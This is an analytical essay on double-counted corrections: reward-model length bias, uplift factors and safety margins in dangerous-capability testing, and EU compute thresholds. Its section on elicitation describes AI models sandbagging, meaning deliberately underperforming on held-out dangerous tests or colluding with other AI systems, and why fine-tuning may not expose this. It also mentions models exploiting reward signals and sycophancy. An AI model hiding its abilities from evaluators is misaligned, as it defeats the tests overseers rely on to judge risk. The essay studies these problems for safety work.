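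In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) corrected a reward model's scores without changing the model. They plotted score against length for a large batch of answers and drew a smooth curve through the points by fitting a straight line around each length. They then subtracted the height of the curve from each score, leaving the difference between that answer's score and the typical score for its length. The method assumes that average true quality is the same at every length. It can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one ordinary processor, so it is easy to add to a pipeline that already has other corrections.

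During reinforcement learning, trainers usually subtract a length penalty. In Singhal and colleagues' version, the corrected reward is

*R + (1 − length/N)σ*

where *R* is the original reward, *N* is the length that answers should not exceed, and *σ* is the recent spread of the scores. An answer half as long as *N* gains half of *σ*, and one twice as long loses all of it. The spread matters because reward models use different scales. Huang and colleagues tried one fixed penalty on several reward models and found that it did nothing for some of them. It also matters which answers the adjustment applies to. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that a bonus for brevity worked better when only correct answers could earn it. Otherwise a short wrong answer could earn about as much as a long correct one.

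Cai and colleagues write that correcting the reward model and correcting during reinforcement learning "may be complementary". There is some reason to use both, since the first can leave most of the length correlation in place. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a reward model whose scores had a correlation of 0.53 with length, even though its training data contained no explicit preference for long answers. The study's best correction lowered this only to 0.47. A later correction would need to cover only the remainder.

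### How much of the effect is a real preference?

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that earlier methods overcorrect because they treat all questions alike. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. Among the reward models Bu and colleagues trained on WebGPT, the uncorrected one agreed with human choices 62.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 59.1% with balanced data and to 57.9% with ODIN. Their method, which adds a component that adjusts the weight given to length based on the question, reached 63.2%.

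They also divided the test pairs into two groups by comparing the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. In the group they called length-sensitive, the error rate rose from 19% without correction to 44% with balancing and 45% with ODIN. In the other group, it fell from 64% to 37% and 39%. Bu and colleagues see the rise as damage to a legitimate preference, but the loss of a shortcut could also explain it. A model that always picks the longer answer makes no mistakes on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, so any correction that removes this shortcut will cause new errors on those pairs.

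Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) interpret a similar drop this way in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. Their correction lowered accuracy on pairs with a longer preferred answer from 81% to 74% and raised it on pairs with a shorter preferred answer from 57% to 66%. Overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.8%, and it rose slightly with a different base model. The fall in overall accuracy is therefore better evidence for Bu and colleagues' argument than the errors in either group.

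The models they trained with these rewards provide further evidence. Before reinforcement learning, answers averaged 198 tokens. Training with the uncorrected reward model raised this to 261, and training with balanced data cut it to 125. GPT-4o preferred the uncorrected model's answers to the balanced model's by 45% to 25%, with the rest tied. GPT-4o may favour long answers too, but that can't fully explain its preferences, because it also preferred answers from Bu and colleagues' own method, which averaged 228 tokens, to the uncorrected model's longer ones, by 37% to 28%.

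Nobody can measure the real preference for longer answers directly from human choices, because those choices mix a wish for detail with the raters' own bias. The preferred answer was the longer one in 60% of Cai and colleagues' test pairs and in 58% of Zhao and colleagues'. In other test sets, the shorter answer is more often the correct one. On RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. Huang and colleagues got their best results there by removing 1.4 times the length effect they had measured. A team that tuned its correction on RewardBench would therefore see overcorrection as an improvement.

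The length effect also varies with the length of the answer. Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone, then retrained the reward model so that its scores no longer followed the predicted curve. The curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell. A constant penalty per token fits this curve badly. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that. A trainer who measures the effect on short answers and subtracts 0.5 per 100 tokens will take 2.0 from a 400-token answer that had gained only 0.5. Zhao and colleagues aimed to remove the whole curve, though they acknowledged that people may prefer longer answers for some questions.

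Even the direction of the length bias can depend on the test. Fein and colleagues compared correct answers to school maths problems, about 170 words long, with versions padded to about 480 words. Several newer reward models scored the padded versions lower, including a Skywork model based on Llama. Yet on a broad mix of questions, the Skywork model's scores rose with length, with a correlation of 0.27. Teams using different tests could therefore disagree about whether the model needs a length penalty.

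### Two corrections on one slope

Suppose a reward model's score rises by 0.5 for every 100 extra words. Of that, 0.2 reflects what people want and 0.3 is bias. One team calibrates the scores after training and removes the whole 0.5. Another team, working from studies of the uncorrected model, adds a penalty of 0.3 per 100 words.

| Corrections | Change in score per 100 extra words | Error |
|---|---|---|
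| None | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Penalty only | +0.2 | 0 |
| Calibration only | 0 | −0.2 |
| Calibration, then penalty | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Penalty, then calibration fitted to the new scores | 0 | −0.2 |

With both corrections, the slope is −0.3 instead of the correct +0.2. The calibration causes 0.2 of the error by treating a real preference as bias, and the penalty causes the other 0.3 by removing the bias again. If one answer is 200 words longer than another and otherwise equal, people would value it 0.4 more, but its corrected score is 0.6 lower. Applying the calibration last avoids the double count because it sets the slope to zero regardless of earlier corrections, but this still removes the real preference.

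A small error in the slope matters more in training than in a ranking, because a model can easily change the length of its answers. For example, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on maths problems with a length correction applied at different strengths. Without the correction, answers became 35% shorter. With the full correction, they became 34% longer and ran into the length limit. In both cases the model was exploiting whatever link between length and reward remained. The full correction had reversed the direction of the error, even though no second team had also corrected for length.

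Huang and colleagues combined two corrections for length. They subtracted a fixed penalty, then fitted their calibration to the penalised scores. Under their published method, the penalty should make no difference. It is linear in length, and the calibration fits straight lines, so refitting should add back whatever the penalty subtracts. The results on RewardBench were close to this, with the combination raising the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, against 2.9 for calibration alone.

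The combination did worse on AlpacaEval, a test that compares chatbots' answers to a fixed set of instructions. Huang and colleagues measured how much a chatbot's results shifted when they told it to be brief or detailed. With calibration alone, this sensitivity was 9% to 12% for all eight reward models. Applying the penalty before calibration raised it for seven of them, in one case from 9% to 26%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the penalty had more effect because answers on AlpacaEval differ more in length. But a fully refitted calibration would have cancelled the penalty there too, so some of it probably remained.

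A different combination avoided the problem because its two corrections had different targets. In *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Shi and colleagues found that reward models can come to favour a format, such as a technical article, even when the user asked for an advertisement. Reward models learn by comparing answers to the same request, so adding a constant to the scores of all those answers doesn't change the comparisons. Training therefore leaves the constant for each request undetermined, and the model may come to associate it with the format that answers to that request usually take. To correct this, they estimated the average score for each request and subtracted it.

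Subtracting the same amount from the score of every answer to a request doesn't change the answers' order, so it can't correct for length a second time within that request. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, a model trained with ODIN alone scored 42.3%, one with the format correction alone 43.8%, and one with both 45.6%. The reward models became less accurate as Wang and colleagues gave the corrections more weight.

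In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to the double count in the example. They trained a small language model with the Skywork reward model that had marked down padded maths answers. The reward model's makers had already curated its training data against length bias. Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty and chose its size in advance instead of fitting it to the remaining bias. As they raised the penalty from zero, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a quiz with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%.

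Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues think it pushed the model towards overconfidence by discouraging hedging, which takes extra words. They were not testing for double counting and did not repeat the experiment with an uncorrected reward model, so it is unknown how much of the loss came from correcting length twice and how much a single penalty would have caused.

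They also retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. When they pooled all AlpacaEval questions, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But when they compared answers to the same question, the four newest reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was further from zero than before.

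A length correction can overshoot when some questions need long answers that also tend to score well. If scores rise by 0.5 per 100 words across all questions but by only 0.1 among answers to the same question, subtracting 0.5 everywhere leaves a slope of −0.4 among those answers. This affects training and answer selection, which both compare answers to the same question. On maths problems, the calibrated models made the opposite error and favoured longer answers, and one of them became 3.6 points worse at picking correct solutions.

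### Would length-controlled evaluation reveal answers that are too short?

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 usually judges a model's answers against those of a baseline model. Because GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, a developer could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model being tested and the difference in length. It then estimates how often the model would have won if the answers had been equally long. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

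The adjustment corrects for a judge's bias against short answers, but it can also hide what those answers leave out. Suppose a model's answers are much shorter than the baseline's and win 35% of the time. If the regression attributes the whole shortfall to length, the adjusted win rate is 50%. But if half of that length effect, measured in log-odds, reflects missing content that readers would have wanted, the adjusted win rate should be about 42%. The regression can't separate bias from missing content because it uses only the judge's choices and the lengths. Like calibration, it treats the whole length effect as bias, so it can hide the error that an excessive correction in training has caused.

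The length-controlled win rate still detects answers that are poor for reasons other than length. Kim and colleagues trained one model with ODIN and another with their own method. Both wrote answers about half as long as those of the model they started from, but the length-controlled win rate was 12% for the ODIN model and 37% for theirs.

The ODIN model did worse than the starting model on both measures. Its raw win rate was 11%, against 26% for the starting model, a gap of 14 points before rounding. With length control, the rates were 12% and 17%, a gap of 5 points. Length control may have narrowed the gap by removing the judge's bias or by hiding missing content. Zhao and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because their correction shortened answers while raising both win rates.

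Neither kind of win rate shows whether a model has become overconfident. In Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, the harm from shorter answers appeared on TriviaQA, but scores on the multiple-choice MMLU test did not change. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training, and none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the method.

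### Other reward-model biases

Reward models also favor other superficial features, some of which are correlated with length. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text. Longer answers have more room for these. Huang and colleagues corrected for length and for formatting such as lists and headings. Correcting for length alone improved accuracy on RewardBench by 2.9 points and correcting for formatting alone by 1.9, but correcting for both improved it by only 2.6. They suggest that length and formatting are correlated.

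Apart from length, the clearest measurements of overcorrection are for confidence. Reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that sound certain, whether or not they are right. Fein and colleagues found the directions in a reward model's activations that correspond to stated confidence, then removed them at different strengths. The table shows how closely the level of confidence the reward model scored highest matched whether the answer was correct. Higher numbers are better.

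| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | One and a half times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI (Llama, 8B) | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At full strength, the correction more than doubled the match for the first model but cut it by more than half for the other two, whose original preferences contained more useful information. At one and a half times full strength, the correction reverses the original signal instead of removing it, and the match almost vanished for all three.

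Unlike a penalty, a correction of this kind has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice at full strength, because the first pass leaves nothing in those directions to remove. Two teams could both use the same correction without counting the bias twice, although they would still lose any useful information it removed.

Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user, which is known as sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions the models could otherwise get right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it between 24% and 63% of the time. Attempts to remove this bias in the same way also made the models less likely to prefer answers that agreed with users who were right, or did other damage. Fein and colleagues did not report a reversal, in which a reward model favours answers because they disagree with the user.

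## Capability tests: does the safety margin repeat an earlier correction?

Few people dispute that capability tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, but developers can correct for this in several places. Testers can work harder to bring out the model's ability, analysts can scale up its score, and policy staff can set the alert threshold below the capability level they consider dangerous. These corrections overlap only if they account for the same problem. A safety margin for weak prompts may repeat a correction that testers have already made by improving the prompts, but a margin for capability gains between tests does not.

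### Why tests run low

A model can fail a task for trivial reasons even when it is able to do it. It may refuse because the task looks harmful, put its answer in the wrong format, or submit unchecked work with most of its budget unused. Someone who stole the model could train it not to refuse, and a patient user could find better prompts. Testers who use the model without any such changes will underestimate what these people could do with it.

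When a test understates what a model can do, testers can try harder to elicit its abilities. They can fine-tune the model, allow it more attempts, or write a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Or they can leave the test as it is and multiply the result by an uplift factor. Both remedies correct the same shortfall, so a factor estimated from careless tests is too large for a test with strong elicitation.

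In practice the two remedies can be hard to tell apart. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for company safety policies from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Developers who adopt it commit to following METR's elicitation guidelines. Under those guidelines, testers practise on one set of tasks, measure the model on another, and sort its failures. *Spurious* failures, such as refusals and software bugs, have an easy fix that works for almost any task. *Real* failures, such as muddled reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Some failures are *trade-offs*, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. For instance, a model that checks every step makes fewer mistakes but may run out of budget.

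Testers try to reduce all of these failures during practice. In the final test they let the real failures stand, but they must deal with every spurious one, either by fixing the problem and running the task again or by counting the run as a success. Counting a failed run as a success corrects the score without using an explicit multiplier. It is meant to show what moderate extra effort would achieve without testers having to make all of that effort. Sorting failures into real and spurious relies on judgement, since METR based the categories on experience and had not tested them experimentally.

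Suppose the model in the opening example completes 40 of the 100 break-in tasks, and the testers decide that ten of its failures were spurious. They report 50, which is its real ability. An analyst who has read that tests miss a fifth of what models can do then multiplies the 50 by 1.25 and gets 62.5, although that factor was right only for the uncorrected score of 40.

### How much do ordinary tests miss?

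Recent measurements show large shortfalls, but their size depends heavily on the test setup. In 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens models could use on each hacking task in a set. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only with at least ten million tokens, and some tasks took 50 million. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25%. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the testing company Irregular, likewise concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

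An uplift factor is valid only for the token budget it starts from. Suppose a model completes 40% of the tasks with one million tokens and 50% with ten million. Testers who stopped at one million can multiply their score by 1.25 to estimate the score at ten million. If they used ten million, their score already includes that gain, and they would need a new estimate of what 100 million might add.

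AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research that compares the gains from elicitation to those from training a model with five to twenty times as much computation. The geometric mean of that range is 10, and the true figure could be twice or half as large. Analysts who have done no elicitation of their own could reasonably apply a correction of 10 and a margin of 2, which multiply to 20. If they apply the correction and the policy staff separately allow for the worst case of 20, the total is 200, because the 20 already includes the correction.

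Testers can also measure a gain that has little to do with dangerous ability. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), models wrote scaffolds for themselves or for weaker models. On one platform, self-built scaffolds raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and scaffolds from stronger models raised it by 31. Testers who relied on the model's own scaffolds would have missed almost half of the available gain. But the best scaffolds worked partly by exploiting regularities in the benchmark, such as the way its questions used negation. That part of the gain may not carry over to other tasks, so an uplift factor based on all 31 points could be too large for those tasks.

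### The allowances in Anthropic's first policy

In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, and Anthropic promised to pause training if a model came close to the next level before the matching safeguards were ready. One danger at level 3 was that a model might start to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic planned to test for this with tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours, such as building a simple computer worm. Anthropic allowed for error in several ways.

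| Allowance | Purpose | What it could repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation close to the best that Anthropic knew of | To find what a thief could get out of a stolen model | Nothing earlier |
| A higher spending limit per attempt | To allow for known improvements not yet in use | Nothing, if the testers had not made those improvements |
| A pass for one success in ten tries | To allow for easy improvements in reliability | The elicitation, if it had already made them |
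| An alarm at half of the tasks | To put the safety buffer into practice | Nothing, because it is the buffer in other units |
| A buffer of 6x in effective compute | To allow for growth between tests and during them | The elicitation, if staff also sized it for weak tests |

The rule of one success in ten is the most likely to repeat an earlier correction. Anthropic explained that a model that passes a task 10% of the time "can likely be easily improved" to succeed far more often, which is a forecast of what further elicitation would add. But the testers were already supposed to fine-tune the model on similar tasks, give it good tools and read its transcripts for avoidable failures. If they did this well, fewer easy improvements would remain.

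The rule makes the alarm more sensitive than "half of the tasks" suggests. If a model succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten is

1 − (1 − *p*)^10

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 6.7%. So if all the tasks are equally hard, a model that fails 93% of its attempts will pass about half the tasks.

There are good reasons to keep the rule even after strong elicitation. A thief might train the model on the exact task, which the testers were not allowed to do. An attacker who can recognise a failure and try again may need only one success in ten attempts. In that case the rule measures the danger directly rather than correcting for a known bias. The policy's wording permitted a double count, but nothing in it shows that one took place.

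Anthropic's wording could also have led staff to apply the buffer twice. In the main text, Anthropic defined the dangerous level itself as success on 50% of the tasks, but in the appendix it described the same figure as a cautious one, chosen to implement the buffer. Staff who had read only the main text could have taken 50% as the dangerous level and set an alarm 6x below it.

The buffer's main purpose was to cover a model's progress between tests and during testing, not to correct for weak tests. Anthropic measured the buffer in effective compute, roughly the computation that a model would have needed without any improvement in training methods. It planned to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model could fall just short of the alarm in one test and have almost four times as much effective compute by the next. With the alarm set 6x below the danger level, that model would still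 be about 1.5x below it, which let training continue while the testers worked.

Yet Anthropic also relied on the buffer to cover under-elicitation. If it discovered that a model already on sale could pass the tests, it would stop taking new customers, but it expected that "given the safety buffer" it would seldom have to withdraw the model. This works for a model early in the testing interval, but a model at the end has only the 1.5x left. If the tests had missed a factor of 5, the low end of the range that AISI cites, that model would be 3.3 times past the danger level. This weakness is the opposite of a double count, because one buffer had to cover both the testing interval and under-elicitation but was large enough for only one of them.

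Anthropic also planned for alarms that sounded too early. If a test set off the alarm, staff had to pause training and check whether the test was "overly conservative", meaning it created a buffer of more than 6x. If it was, and the model was not close to the next level, they had to build new tests and update the policy before training resumed. This clause is unusual because it treats too much caution as a fault to repair. But it applied only after an alarm, and staff needed a better way than the test itself to judge how far the model was from danger. Anthropic's changelog lists no policy revision in the next 13 months, so the company apparently never completed this procedure.

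### What replaced the buffer

Anthropic dropped the 6x buffer in October 2024, along with a rule about spending 1% of a model's training computation on elicitation. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that specific methods can go out of date as research advances, that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set a precise buffer size, and that tests fixed in advance might miss new risks or be too cautious.

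From then on, testers had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally what further scaling and research would add. If staff keep these two allowances separate, the first covers what attackers can do now and the second covers what they may be able to do later. Anthropic also stopped treating its original self-copying test as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind did not call for them. The trigger had therefore been too sensitive because Anthropic had misjudged the threat, not because it had counted under-elicitation twice.

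In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months with its evidence about what its models can do, its safeguards, and the remaining risk. The policy no longer contains a numerical buffer, so nobody can multiply it by an uplift factor. But people can still apply the same caution twice when they make judgements, and this is harder to notice without numbers. For example, a tester might describe a model as close to a threshold because tests tend to underestimate capability, and an executive who has heard the same thing about tests might then treat the model as having crossed it.

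### Two provisions of the EU Code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, and two of its provisions deal with under-elicitation. Appendix 3.2 requires developers who sign the Code to use state-of-the-art techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model. Measure 4.1 then requires them to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties in the assessment, and the Code's first example of these is under-elicitation.

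The two provisions are compatible if the margin covers only the under-elicitation that testers could not eliminate. Several details favour this reading. Minimising a risk can still leave some of it in place. The drafters wrote of "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties", which fits a margin better than a correction of known size. They also considered 20 working days enough for most tests, and an attacker may have much longer. Measure 4.1 lists improvements that arrive after the test separately, so the margin for under-elicitation need not cover them.

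But the Code does not tell developers to reduce the margin when their elicitation improves. It also suggests that they consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could easily lead them to correct for the same gap twice. METR's template similarly proposes a margin for under-elicitation "perhaps based on historical precedent". Suppose a developer finds that its tests over the past two years underestimated capabilities by a factor of 5, mostly because they stopped at one million tokens. It now tests with ten million and fine-tunes the model as well. If it still bases its margin on the old record, it will be correcting for limitations that the new test has already addressed.

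During training, developers may run lighter tests that do not have to meet the standard in Appendix 3.2. These tests probably miss more than the full ones, so a developer that bases its safety margin on them could make the margin too wide for the full assessment.

The residual reading fits the text better, but developers can comply with the Code under either reading. A reviewer could find out which one a developer has adopted by asking whether the margin would shrink if the testers doubled their effort. Developers must give regulators details of their margins, but the Code does not explicitly include this question.

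Some comparisons need hardly any margin for under-elicitation. A developer may skip parts of the assessment if a new model is no more capable than an older one already found safe. In the August 2025 version of its template, METR applied the same safety margins to this comparison as to the decision about whether a risk is acceptable. But if the developer tests both models in the same way and each test misses the same share of the model's ability, the errors cancel out. A margin is still useful in case the new model gains more from good elicitation than the old one did.

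### An alarm five times too early

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a developer measures ability in units of effective compute and considers a model dangerous at 600. It wants a 6x buffer, so it sets its alarm at a reported level of 100. Its basic test underestimates ability by a factor of 5, so a model whose true level is 100 scores only 20. The testers then learn to fine-tune the model before each test, which eliminates the underestimate. But an analyst following last year's instructions still multiplies the new result by 5.

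A model with a true level of 20 now scores 20, and the analyst reports 100. The alarm therefore goes off when the model is 30 times below the danger level, instead of the intended 6.

| Test | Uplift factor | True level at the alarm | Distance from danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic test, missing 5x | None | 500 | 1.2x |
| Basic test, missing 5x | 5 | 100 | 6x |
| Fine-tuning closes the gap | None | 100 | 6x |
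| Fine-tuning closes the gap | 5 | 20 | 30x |
| Fine-tuning leaves a gap of 1.25x | 5 | 25 | 24x |
| Fine-tuning leaves a gap of 1.25x | 1.25 | 100 | 6x |

The uplift factor is the duplicate here, because it repeats the correction already made by fine-tuning. The buffer allows for growth between tests, so the developer would need it even if the tests were perfect. A manager who saw only the 30x might cut the buffer, since it is the most visible allowance, and lose the protection against growth. The uplift factor would then protect the developer only by accident, and only until someone corrected it.

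The ratios are easier to judge when converted to time. Anthropic's 2026 policy, in a footnote, uses a ninefold increase in effective compute to illustrate a normal year's progress. At that pace, a 6x buffer gives about ten months' warning and a 30x buffer about 19, so the double count would bring the pause forward by roughly nine months. If neither remedy were applied, the warning would shrink to one month, and a model could pass the danger level well before the next test was due.

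### Do companies close the gap?

The example assumes that the testers closed the gap, but there is evidence that companies often do not. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were all under-eliciting their models, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell how badly. Testers can under-elicit a model by withholding useful tools or by allowing a single attempt where an attacker would make many.

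An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy conceded part of this after the 2024 revision. The company had said it considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. The employee clarified that there had been significant under-elicitation, but the models were so far from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make them reach those thresholds.

Supporters of layered caution can fairly cite this remark, because the testers' correction was incomplete and the distance from the threshold made up for it. Anyone who had removed that distance as a duplicate, because the policy already required near-best elicitation, would have relied on work the testers had not fully done. But the distance depended mostly on how capable models were at the time. It shrinks as models improve, while the shortfall in the tests remains unless somebody fixes it.

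The earlier rule for insurance also applies here, where *q* is the chance that testers fail to close the gap. If they fail one time in twenty, a second full correction is worthwhile only if an underestimate is more than 19 times as bad as an overestimate.

Outsiders cannot work out *q* from what companies publish. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. These reports were among the most detailed of spring 2025, but all of them described the elicitation conditions poorly. A reader who does not know whether the testers fine-tuned the model, or how many attempts it had, cannot tell whether an uplift factor would account for something the tests missed or repeat a correction the testers had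 already made.

Evidence of under-elicitation therefore justifies correcting the score only once. If a test understates a capability by a factor of 5 and the testers haven't adjusted for it, multiplying the score by 5 is the first correction. If the analyst doesn't know whether they have adjusted for it, it is safest to ask them. If they can't say, the analyst could report the result both with and without the factor, so that the board can see how much the factor changes it.

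### When does elicitation limit the risk at all?

Evaluators who use uplift factors and margins assume that elicitation gets reasonably close to what a model could do in the world. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains when this assumption holds. The answer depends on whether the danger comes from people who misuse the model or from the model itself.

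To test what human attackers could do, testers need a team at least as capable as the likely attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and have more skill, and they can read the same published research. If so, the test gives an upper limit on what those attackers could achieve. The score is then already cautious, and adding a margin for under-elicitation relative to the same attackers would repeat that caution.

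The limit holds only for a fixed situation. After a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, AI researchers around the world may keep finding better methods for years, and no single team can match all of them. The developer can't take the release back, so it has to allow for those improvements in advance. If it keeps the model on its own secure servers instead, it can repeat the tests as methods improve and act if the results become worrying, so its margin has to cover only the time until the next test.

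A model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately underperform in a test. Fine-tuning can remove sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks and the training penalises it. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who trains on five and tests on the other five. If the model sandbags on only one of the test tasks, such as colluding with other AI systems, training on the first five may not change that. Training can also fail to bring out a model's full ability when people cannot demonstrate or recognise its best work. In one research benchmark, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts, so a model trained to imitate the experts might have done worse.

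Redwood Research accepts that elicitation may leave some underperformance, as long as a safety margin covers it. The EU Code can also be read this way, with the margin covering what remains after elicitation. But past tests are a poor guide to how large a margin sandbagging requires. They show how much testers missed by using weak prompts and small token budgets on models that were trying to succeed. A model that deliberately hides an ability could underperform by any amount, and multiplying a score of zero by an uplift factor of 5 still gives zero.

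## Compute thresholds: which adjustments count the same progress?

A model can lower its test score by underperforming on purpose, but it can't change how much computation was used to train it. Developers can also estimate that amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. This makes computation a convenient basis for legal thresholds, but several people may adjust a threshold for the same improvement in training methods.

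### The thresholds and how they count

Regulators count floating-point operations, the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Under the EU's AI Act, they presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for serious risks, work to reduce them, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers. California's SB 53, a law on the largest models, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

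When EU legislators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in late 2023, few models besides GPT-4 were thought to exceed it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the law counts training computation because it is usually proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, and so reflects both in one number. The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for ability but the most suitable one for now. It also set a lower threshold of 10^23, above which a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose. It based that figure on eight models with roughly a billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training.

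As a general rule, developers count all computation that contributed to a model's abilities. This covers the main training run, later fine-tuning, and privately generating *synthetic data* (training examples written by a model). If a model writes 100 examples and the developer keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out the computation used for tests, failed experiments, training reward models, and generating publicly available synthetic data.

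They can work out the total from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For many language models there is also a shortcut,

*C* ≈ 6*PD*

where *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22.

The true figure may differ from the reported one by up to 30%, so a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 could have used slightly more than 10^25. The error is not known to lean either way, so it justifies a safety margin at most. Developers and officials can still both apply that margin. If developers add 30% to their estimates, and officials investigate every report above 7.7 × 10^24 because the true figure might be 30% higher, a model with a best estimate of about 5.9 × 10^24 attracts an investigation.

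### Can the same operations count twice?

A developer could count synthetic data twice by mixing methods of estimating compute. Suppose a group of chips performs 7 × 10^24 operations for training and 2 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic examples. The total, 9 × 10^24, is below the threshold. Chip hours cover both jobs, so if staff calculate the total from chip hours and then add the operations for the examples because the guidelines require counting them, they will report 1.1 × 10^25.

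The rules for *merging*, which combines the parameters of several models into one, are less clear. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes two specialised versions for 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them. The developer has used 9 × 10^24 operations in all. But each version took 8.5 × 10^24 including the base, and adding the totals for the two versions gives 1.7 × 10^25, which counts the base model twice. The Commission tells developers to include the computation behind the merged parameters and doesn't mention models that share a base. Its wording therefore permits the double count, although "cumulative" computation most naturally means that each operation counts once.

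The opposite problem arises in *distillation*, where a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, parent model. The developer counts the operations the parent uses to generate private examples, but not those used to train the parent. A small model could take 10^24 operations to train, learn from a parent that took 5 × 10^25, and remain far below the threshold. The guidelines are also hard to reconcile when the small model starts as a cut-down copy of its parent, because developers must count the training behind any parameters they reuse but may ignore the training of a parent used in distillation.

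A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. A company could therefore use 3 × 10^25 operations to modify a model that took 10^26 without reaching the limit, although that is three times the main threshold of 10^25 for a new model. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed limit applies instead. For a model already classed as a systemic risk, this is a third of the main threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. In this example, the original developer's secrecy makes the limit ten times stricter. Lowering the main threshold too far would also lower this fixed limit.

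### Four reasons for a lower threshold

People who argue for a lower threshold, or for a margin below the present one, usually cite better algorithms, gains from post-training, more computation when a model is used, or measurement error. *Post-training* is everything after a model has learned to predict text, including the reinforcement learning that teaches it to reason and use tools. Measurement error is separate from the other three and, at 30%, much smaller. The other three overlap by an amount that depends on how researchers measured them.

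A common estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given result in pre-training falls about threefold a year. Researchers can measure this by checking how well models predict text before any post-training. An estimate from December 2025 is higher, at 16 to 60 times a year, because it includes post-training.

Studies that start from the abilities of finished models usually include gains from post-training. For example, Epoch AI combines the trend in its index of model capabilities with data on training compute, then splits the improvement into a part due to more compute and a part due to better software. The index covers models after post-training, so gains from reinforcement learning can end up in the software part. Reasoning models also generate many tokens before they answer. If researchers scored them that way, the software part also includes some of the benefit of more compute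 at inference.

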